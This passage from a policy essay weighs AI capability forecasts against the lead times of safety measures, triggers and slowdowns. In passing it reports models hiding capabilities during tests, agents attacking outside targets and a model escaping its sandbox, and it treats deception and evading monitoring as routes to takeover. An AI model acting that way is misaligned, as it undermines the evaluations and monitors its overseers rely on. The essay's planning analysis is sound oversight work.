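| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
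| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Surveys of AI researchers give an even wider spread. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 80 per cent intervals for the combined answers stretched from years to centuries.

### The newest forecasts

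On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given this a 28 per cent chance of happening before January 2029, a deadline one year later.

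They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

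Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's own researchers thought much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Planners should give a forecast based on one such study less weight than a result that several groups have reproduced.

The forecast date also depends on the method, even among people who accept the speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their main model that matched the speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from researchers' own estimates of how much AI raised their productivity gave mid-2028.

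Even if AI automates research in 2027, it may not gain the ability to take control soon afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress afterwards. The time between the two thresholds is therefore uncertain too.

### What METR measures

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent.

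In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours for public models and were doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. Growth has sped up repeatedly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

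The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the figures for how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

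### Why a steady trend does not give a date

A planner needs to know what horizon the threshold requires to turn the trend into a date, and nobody knows this. In the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo once assumed that an "automated coder", for which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI, needed a horizon of three years of work. He cut this to one year in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It is also unclear whether any particular horizon would be enough.

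The table shows when the horizon would reach three possible levels, starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and counting a working year as 2,000 hours. One column uses the current doubling time, and the other uses the historical doubling time of about seven months.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2027 | June 2028 |
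| One year of work | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three years of work | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The dates span almost four years, although they all start from the same measurement. If that measurement were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the middle column would move by only about four months. More precise tests of today's models would therefore narrow the range much less than knowing the required level and the future pace would.

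The doublings may not all be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A smooth line on METR's chart can therefore hide differences in difficulty.

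Another problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon for real work stayed at 1/33 of the forecast, it would reach any given length about 18 months later than forecast. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

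Work that requires judgement could hold back automated research in particular. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

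The pace may change in either direction. AI that speeds up research could shorten the doubling time further. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. As of November 2026, this slowdown had not appeared, but the prediction covers another year. Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately, a possibility that the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts leave out.

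The threshold at which AI could take control from people is even harder to date, because there is no trend to extend. That ability would depend on how well a model can deceive, plan and attack, and also on how closely people watch it and how well they protect their computers. The same model might therefore cross the threshold only if these precautions are weak.

### How forecasts have moved since 2020

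On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, the average forecast time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier. Researchers' timelines also shortened, but more slowly, by about 30 per cent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

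In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour horizon at an 80 per cent success rate by the end of 2026, and a model did so in April.

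The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Company leaders, by contrast, have expected advances slightly too early. Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. In early 2025, for example, Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 he still expected it to take another one or two years. Progress has also been somewhat slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that it had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

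Not every date should move closer. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Many have also changed their methods since their worst misses, and Todd's forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his methods at the end of 2025.

Revised forecasts can also overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By March, after METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original figure, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

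A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99 per cent of remote jobs was 2027. He later pushed his dates back, then brought them forward again. In August 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and less than three months later he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A plan that works only if today's median is right to within a year could be out of date by the next quarterly update.

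## When to start: setting lead times against a spread of dates

A measure is late if the capability threshold arrives before the measure works. A forecast that spreads its probabilities over many years can't settle whether that will happen, but it does give the chance:

chance of being late = chance that T < s + L

T is the date when the threshold arrives, s is the date when work on the measure starts, and L is the measure's lead time. The measure takes effect at s + L, so the chance that it is late is the forecast probability that T falls before that date. For example, Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gives a 28 per cent chance that AI as good as top experts will arrive by January 2029. A measure with a two-year lead time, started in January 2027, would take effect in January 2029, so under this forecast it has a 28 per cent chance of being late.

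A planner can also begin with the risk they are willing to accept. The latest safe start is the last date on which they can begin and still keep the chance of finishing too late below a chosen limit:

latest safe start = date by which the threshold has the tolerated chance of having arrived − L

With a limit of 28 per cent, the latest safe start for the two-year measure is January 2027. For a six-year measure it was January 2023.

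### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem for longer, because organisations need years to replace the encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave a simple test of whether an organisation has left the change too late:

x + y > z

Suppose an organisation's information must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later.

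Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, needs five years to change its encryption, and will face a working quantum computer in 12 years. Ten plus five is more than 12, so if the hospital starts now, anything it sends between year 2 and year 5 will use the old encryption and still be sensitive when the computer arrives. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish by year 2, so it should have started three years ago.

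For AI measures, y is the lead time and z is the time left until the threshold. For most of these measures, x is zero. A law on testing models, for instance, only has to work from the day a dangerous model exists. But x matters for a developer that sends model weights between sites over encrypted lines, because a spy could record the transfer and break the encryption four years later, when the model may still be dangerous.

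Mosca gave probabilities for z instead of a single date. The 2015 paper put the chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how one reads the surveyed experts' answers. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) raised that to 28 to 49 per cent. For an organisation whose x and y add up to ten years, the estimated chance of being too late rose by 9 to 15 percentage points between the two surveys.

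The early part of a forecast matters more here than its centre. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, finds that different methods of predicting when the quantum computer will arrive still disagree by about a decade. It puts the most probable period in the 2040s, with a real chance of arrival within ten years, and concludes that the uncertainty strengthens the case for acting now. That is right for anyone whose x and y add up to about ten years, since they would be late if the computer arrived sooner than that. Someone who could change their encryption in six months and had no old secrets to protect could wait.

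Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider these weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. But planners who had defined z as the time until a quantum computer arrives had left out another way for the same encryption to fail. An AI threshold likewise needs a definition that covers the different ways of reaching it. A forecast of when AI could help with a biological weapon, for example, should include specialised biology models as well as the next general-purpose model.

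The lead times changed as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. The companies have yet to meet these targets, and Cloudflare had been promoting the new methods for almost a decade, so an organisation that hasn't started shouldn't expect to be as quick.

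### Two measures and two forecasts

The table compares a measure that takes two years to put in place with one that takes six, each started in either January 2027 or January 2031. Kokotajlo forecasts a 28 per cent chance of arrival by January 2029, 63 per cent by January 2033 and 76 per cent by January 2037.

Ord's forecast, from his essay for Forethought, is wider, with a 10% chance of arrival within three years, 20% within five years, and 50% by 2038. The table uses linear interpolation between these points, so its later figures for Ord are approximate.

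| Forecast | Lead time | Late if begun in January 2027 | Late if begun in January 2031 | Increase from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2 years | 28% | 63% | 35 points |
| Kokotajlo | 6 years | 63% | 76% | 13 points |
| Ord | 2 years | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| Ord | 6 years | 28% | 44% | 16 points |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, a measure that takes six years to put in place and is begun in January 2027 is as likely to be late as one that takes two years and is begun in January 2031, because both would be ready in January 2033.

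The last column shows that, on Kokotajlo's forecast, a four-year delay does almost three times as much damage to the two-year measure as to the six-year one. The delay matters only if the threshold arrives between the two possible finishing dates. For the two-year measure, these are January 2029 and January 2033, the period in which Kokotajlo thinks the AI is most likely to arrive. The six-year measure would finish after that period even if it began at once.

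The latest safe start depends heavily on the limit as well as the forecast:

| Tolerated chance of being late | Lead time | Latest safe start, Kokotajlo | Latest safe start, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | March 2025 | March 2027 |
| 10% | 6 years | March 2021 | March 2023 |
| 50% | 2 years | 2028 | 2036 |
| 50% | 6 years | 2024 | 2032 |

If the latest start date has already passed, the measure can no longer meet the limit. It may still be well worth starting, since a measure that is 63 per cent likely to be late has a 37 per cent chance of being in time.

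A planner who can't decide between the forecasts could use a mixture of several experts' forecasts, which Ord suggests would be a reasonable view to hold. He compares a planner who picks the more convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find no eruption credible.

Mixing forecasts means averaging their probabilities, not their dates. Suppose a planner gives Kokotajlo and Ord equal weight and, for simplicity, ignores the difference between their thresholds. A six-year measure begun in January 2027 would finish in January 2033. The average of the two probabilities that the threshold is reached by then is about 46 per cent, so the measure would be late almost half the time. Averaging the medians, 2030 and 2038, gives 2034, which makes the same measure seem to finish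 a year early.

### Bringing a forecast up to date

Both forecasts are from March 2026, and some of their probability belongs to months that have since passed. If the threshold has not arrived, the planner has to remove that part and scale up the rest:

updated chance = (chance by the finishing date − chance by today) ÷ (1 − chance by today)

Kokotajlo gave the AI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year. If that chance was spread evenly over the months, about 8 points of it fell before January 2027. If the AI has not arrived by then, the 28 per cent figure for a two-year measure drops to 20 ÷ 92, or about 22 per cent, and the 63 per cent figure for a six-year measure drops to about 60 per cent. Ord's figures change less because he gave the AI a smaller chance of arriving in the first year.

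This correction assumes that nothing has changed except the date, but new evidence has since raised the risk far more than the passing of time lowered it. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, even a measure that takes one year to put in place has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being late if begun in January 2027. Anyone using the tables should therefore first replace the forecasts with the latest ones.

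An earlier forecast makes only some measures more urgent. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 65 per cent, a measure that takes a year or longer has at least a 65 per cent chance of being late, whenever it starts. Starting it now instead of later can improve the outcome in at most 35 per cent of cases. Planners who believe the earliest dates should therefore put more effort into measures that take months.

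### Lead times that overrun

So far L has been a fixed number, but the work often takes longer than planned. Four cases from Europe and from Anthropic give an idea of how much:

| Work | Planned time | Actual or latest expected time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, from first meeting | 7 months | 9 months | 1.3 |
| AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, from final approval | 26 months | 42 months | 1.6 |
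| The most delayed AI Act standards, from first request | 23 months | 47 months | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's list of requirements for extreme security | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | About 4 |

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average, and delays attract more attention than work that finishes on time. Anthropic also met one of its other goals almost three months early. But two of the four are still unfinished and could slip again. Doubling the official timetable is a sensible test of a plan, but only a rough guide to what will happen. For a two-year measure begun in January 2027, doubling moves the finishing date from January 2029 to January 2031. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, this raises the chance of being late from 28 per cent to slightly more than half.

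To include the uncertainty properly, a planner works out the chance of being late for a short and a long lead time and then averages the two, giving each its own weight. Take a government that wants a law on frontier AI. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of getting a simple disclosure law, which would take two years, and a 30 per cent chance that only a broad law taking six years will do. If it starts in January 2027, the chance of being late on Kokotajlo's forecast is:

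0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 63% = 38.5%

On Ord's forecast, the same calculation gives about 15 per cent. A government that considered only the more likely case would use 28 and 10 per cent instead, and be overconfident on either forecast.

The sum also assumes that L and T are independent, but they may be correlated. Suppose the threshold will arrive in either 2029 or 2035, with equal chances, and a measure begun in January 2027 will take either two years or six, also with equal chances. The measure will be late only if the threshold comes early and the work is slow, which has a 25 per cent chance if the two are independent. That chance falls to zero if an early threshold always causes enough alarm to make the work quick, and rises to 50 per cent if the rapid AI progress behind it always causes enough confusion to make the work slow.

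Organisations moved their encryption deadlines earlier when the danger looked closer. This was feasible because they were replacing software on their own systems, using standards that NIST had already published. Building projects and court cases can't be sped up nearly as much, even when the danger looks closer.

### When starting early pays

Starting early usually costs something. The developer or government pays sooner, ties up people who could be doing other work, and may have to redo part of the job. It should still start now if

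(chance of being late if begun later − chance of being late if begun now) × harm avoided > extra cost of starting now

The harm avoided is the damage the measure would prevent if it were ready in time. If crossing a threshold without the measure would cause $100 billion of damage, and the measure would prevent half of that, the harm avoided is $50 billion.

With that figure, starting the two-year measure in 2027 instead of 2031 is worth $17.5 billion (35 per cent of $50 billion) on Kokotajlo's forecast and $9 billion on Ord's. If starting early costs an extra $5 billion, the measure should start now on both forecasts, so there is no need to settle which forecaster is right. If it costs an extra $20 billion, the measure should wait on both.

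Which forecast is right affects the decision if the cost lies between the benefits the two imply. At $12 billion, starting now is better on Kokotajlo's forecast, but waiting is better on Ord's. A planner who gives the two equal weight should start, because the average benefit of $13.25 billion exceeds the cost by $1.25 billion. If the planner could find out at once which forecast was right, they would start only if it was Kokotajlo's, and the average gain would rise to $2.75 billion. Finding out is therefore worth up to $1.5 billion, and less if it takes a year, since on Kokotajlo's forecast the risk rises by about nine points with each year of delay.

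For the six-year measure, the order reverses, and the forecast that puts AI later gives the stronger reason to start now. Starting now is worth $8 billion on Ord's forecast and $6.5 billion on Kokotajlo's, so a cost of $7 billion is justified only on Ord's. This is because, as shown earlier, a slow measure would probably miss the threshold anyway on Kokotajlo's forecast.

Some improvements in forecasting don't affect the decision about when to start. If a measure will be ready by 2033 at the latest, it makes no difference whether the threshold arrives in 2045 or 2065. To decide when to start, a planner needs to know only the probability that the threshold will arrive between the possible finishing dates. A forecasting project that estimated this probability more precisely would be more useful than one that narrowed the whole range of arrival dates.

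The rule fails when a threshold has already been crossed, as OpenAI's ratings suggest has happened with serious cyberattacks. The measure will be late whenever it starts, so starting sooner doesn't reduce the chance of being late, and under the rule it would never be worth starting. A planner should instead count the time without protection. If the measure would prevent an average of $10 billion of damage a year, starting it a year sooner is worth $10 billion. The same correction applies, more weakly, to thresholds still to come, because being six months late is usually better than being six years late.

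### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is that an early measure may fit the wrong technology. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, the designs behind today's language models did not exist. He thinks that by 2035 different companies may be in the lead and the core technology may have changed a great deal. A rule designed for today's training methods, or for the few companies that now use them, might then be useless.

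To test this, suppose a measure designed in 2027 has a 30 per cent chance of being useless by the time it matters, while one designed in 2031 has only a 10 per cent chance. The measure succeeds if it is both in time and suitable:

| Two-year measure | Begun in January 2027 | Begun in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 72% × 70% = 50% | 37% × 90% = 33% |
| Ord | 90% × 70% = 63% | 72% × 90% = 65% |

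Starting now is clearly better on Kokotajlo's forecast, unless the chance of an unsuitable early design is above about 54 per cent. The two dates are almost equally good on Ord's forecast, so a modest worry about the technology is enough to justify waiting. The objection is therefore serious for people with long forecasts but fairly weak for people with short ones. Its strength also depends on the measure, since a shielded building is useful whichever model runs inside it, whereas a test for one kind of model may soon be out of date.

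The switch to post-quantum encryption tests the objection, because organisations that moved early had to trust new mathematics. In late 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of several of the replacement methods. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect NIST's new standards either. The early movers therefore chose well, but they might not have if they had moved before NIST's long public contest eliminated the weaker designs.

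They can also limit the damage from a wrong choice. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials now want operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system. In the example above, a similarly adaptable design might cut the chance of an unsuitable measure from 30 to 15 per cent. The chance of success from starting now would then rise to 61 per cent on Kokotajlo's forecast and 77 per cent on Ord's, and starting now would be the better choice on both.

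The NSA (2026), the US agency for electronic intelligence, warned operators of national security systems that delay increases costs and exposes sensitive information. If starting later would cost more, then starting now saves money, and even a small reduction in risk justifies it.

Another argument for waiting is that resources grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, observes that people can invest money, researchers can train other researchers, and past insights can guide later work. The effective altruism movement, which has supported much of the work on AI safety, has grown by about 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would be 1.5 to 2.4 times as large after four years.

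If a two-year measure's benefit is proportional to its resources, waiting until 2031 is worthwhile on Kokotajlo's forecast only if resources grow by more than about 18 per cent a year. On Ord's forecast, growth of about 6 per cent is enough. These figures understate the growth needed, because doubling the money rarely makes a law or an inspectorate twice as good. According to the note itself, delay does harm even for some projects that are most useful if AI arrives late. For example, researchers must be trained before they can train others.

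### If institutions set the pace

Some researchers expect AI's effects on society to arrive well after the abilities that make them possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than the technology will. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention.

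In the model, this view adds a delay between when an AI ability exists and when it can do harm. With a four-year delay, a six-year measure begun in January 2027 is late only if the ability arrives by January 2029. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the delay lowers the chance of being late from 63 to 28 per cent. A planner who accepts this view has much more time, even if they expect AI abilities to arrive soon.

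The extra four-year delay is plausible for widespread unemployment or for failures of AI systems in power stations, but much less so for cyberattacks, weight theft or automated AI research. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to let an AI system prescribe drugs, but a criminal with a stolen model needs nobody's approval, and a frontier developer can put a new model to work on its own research within days.

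The same slow institutions also have to pass the laws and build the regulators. If their slowness also adds four years to the lead time, the six-year measure takes ten years and would be ready in January 2037. Harm would still begin four years after the ability arrives, so the measure would be late if the ability arrives by January 2033. The chance of that is again 63 per cent, so the longer lead time cancels the whole benefit of the delay in harm. A planner who relies on slow institutions to postpone the harm also has to estimate how much they will delay the measure.

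Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and a broad set of defences, rather than simply waiting. They call resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Resilience suits this model well because better hospitals and better-defended networks reduce the damage even when other measures are late, which makes errors in timing less harmful.

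### Projects that take five years or more

Ord thinks that people working on AI risk underrate slow projects, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. His example is a book, which has a lead time of about five years. He forecasts a one-in-five chance that the AI will arrive first, so a book still has 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the chance that the AI arrives first.

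The table of two measures and two forecasts shows how much more good a slow project must do to be worth choosing over a fast one. On Ord's forecast, a project begun in January 2027 has a 90 per cent chance of being finished in time if it takes two years and a 72 per cent chance if it takes six. The six-year project is therefore better if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chances are 72 and 37 per cent, so the slow project must do almost twice as much good. That is demanding but plausible, since Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

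The case for long projects is weaker on the newest forecasts. If the chance of arrival were 60 per cent by January 2029 and 85 per cent by January 2033, a six-year project would have to do about 2.7 times as much good as a two-year one. Many measures that governments and developers are considering could still meet that requirement, because no quick substitute does the same job. Two years of voluntary testing, for instance, can't give anyone the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

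A government also doesn't have to choose a single project. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving quick measures a larger share of effort than the probabilities alone would justify. He is less sure that specialists in AI risk should shift further towards early dates, since many of them already concentrate on the earliest ones. The best mix for one organisation depends on what the others are doing. If ten groups are writing emergency plans for 2028 and nobody is training inspectors for 2033, a government office may do more good by training inspectors, even if it thinks 2028 is the more likely year.

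## Shortening the wait: advance preparation, triggers and slower development

If a measure would come too late, planners can do the slow work before anyone has decided to use it, agree in advance on a signal for switching it on, or try to get AI developers to slow down. The first two let the measure take effect sooner, and the third delays the need for it.

### Build the slow parts now, decide later

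Activation time is the time it takes to switch on a measure whose slow-to-build parts already exist. Thiergart and colleagues aim for an activation time of six months for protection against the most capable states, compared with about five years to build that protection from nothing.

To prepare such an option, a developer lists the parts of the measure and how long each would take from scratch. Anything that takes longer than six months has to be ready before the decision, which on the five-year schedule includes the shielded building, the chips and the vetted custodians. The developer can move the weights and the researchers in after the decision. Preparation does not shorten the five years, so a developer that began in January 2027 would still have no protection before January 2032, but it could delay the decision to operate under SL5 until mid-2031.

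This matters because researchers would object most to the rules. Suppose a site costs $2 billion to build, and working under its rules costs $1 billion a year in lost research. A developer that finishes the site and activates it three years later saves $3 billion compared with moving in at once. If the threshold is never reached, the developer has wasted the $2 billion and the upkeep.

The upkeep is easy to underestimate. If the site needs 40 custodians, a fifth of them leave each year and vetting takes 18 months, the developer must have about 12 candidates in vetting at any time to keep the number steady. Chips also age, and their replacements need the same security features. Researchers change their code constantly, so if the approved version is a year out of date, activation begins with months of rewriting.

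Options like this usually fail because a manager cuts the upkeep when money is tight and nobody notices the damage. A yearly drill would reveal it. The developer could move one team and one model into the site for a week, time each step and fix whatever went wrong.

### Powers granted in advance

A legislature can split a measure in the same way, by voting now on a power that a regulator may need later. Amodei has proposed a power to block dangerous models, and he now wants it to cover internal use and training as well as releases. Lifland expects contested judgement calls but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei suggested that a new law could let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted.

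Existing law might already be enough to impose a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that the US government could make companies slow down today with essentially no further preparation. A reader's comment on the proposal objects that no statute explicitly mentions training runs or capability limits. The government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers do not cover peacetime tariffs. A company could therefore challenge a slowdown order in court, and the order would be harder to challenge if Congress had granted a power for this purpose.

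Legislators also have to update the definitions in such a power as models change, and the regulator has to keep staff who can use it. The power's main drawback is the risk of abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, while a limit on computing would apply to every company equally.

The group also recommends rehearsing a slowdown before anyone needs one. Companies would begin by reserving 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publishing the results. Meanwhile, the government would choose auditors and negotiate what they may see. Anthropic has already let in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it would not have to start these negotiations from scratch.

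### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger is an observable result, such as a test score, that people agree on in advance as the signal to start or activate a measure. It has to occur before the threshold by at least the measure's activation time, or by its full lead time if nobody has prepared anything.

For an ability that grows at a steady rate, the right level follows from the doubling time:

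trigger level = threshold level ÷ 2^(notice needed ÷ doubling time)

The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the threshold is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Notice needed | Doublings in that time | Trigger relative to threshold | Trigger for a 2,000-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
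| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3 times shorter | 630 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 times shorter | 200 hours |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times shorter | 20 hours |

By November 2026, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so under this assumption the trigger for a measure with a two-year lead time has already been met. A company that needs six months to activate a measure could still wait until models can complete tasks of about four months.

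These levels leave no time to test a new model or agree on what the result means. If testing takes the company two months and agreeing takes one, a six-month activation time requires nine months' notice, and the trigger has to be set at 350 hours instead of 630.

A change of pace has a similar effect. A trigger set ten times below the threshold gives 12 months' notice at the current rate, but only eight if the doubling time falls to 2.4 months. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the notice grows to 23 months and the measure is ready almost a year early. Measurement error can also use up the margin. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times as long as measured, which is within the plausible range, more than four of the six months have already passed when the trigger fires.

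The formula also assumes that abilities grow smoothly, but they sometimes jump, as they did on AISI's hardest test network. A trigger set at beating that network would have given no warning.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger set low enough to be safe will often activate a measure that turns out not to be needed. If activation costs $1 billion and having the measure in time would prevent $50 billion of damage, activation is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing the measure is above 2 per cent. For a company that activated at exactly 2 per cent, the measure would prove unnecessary 49 times out of 50, and after a few false alarms its managers would want to raise the threshold. The company can reduce this pressure by tying cheap steps, such as a drill or more frequent tests, to an early trigger and expensive ones to a later trigger.

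Missed alarms are more dangerous. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and a company that wants to avoid the consequences may train its model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill, to see how well it can do, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

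OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a trigger based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They can measure perplexity on ordinary text, without giving the model a task that looks like an exam. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training.

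Tests of whether a model is safe are even weaker. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three such tests in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. One with a 20 per cent risk would pass all three about half the time, so three passes would give little assurance that a system is safe.

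Triggers work best when activation is almost instant. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, the company introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour (Fortune, 2026). If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. The pause doesn't require a meeting first, but it still depends on the monitor detecting the problem.

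### What developers have promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before the matching protections were ready, whatever its competitors did. The revised policy drops that commitment. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, the policy still calls for it to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until its lead is gone. A two-month lead would therefore require a delay of at most two months.

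OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Planners should therefore not count on either company to stop on its own for as long as a slow measure takes to put in place.

Companies sometimes stop without a formal trigger. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. With a more capable model, waiting until something goes wrong before pausing would be too late.

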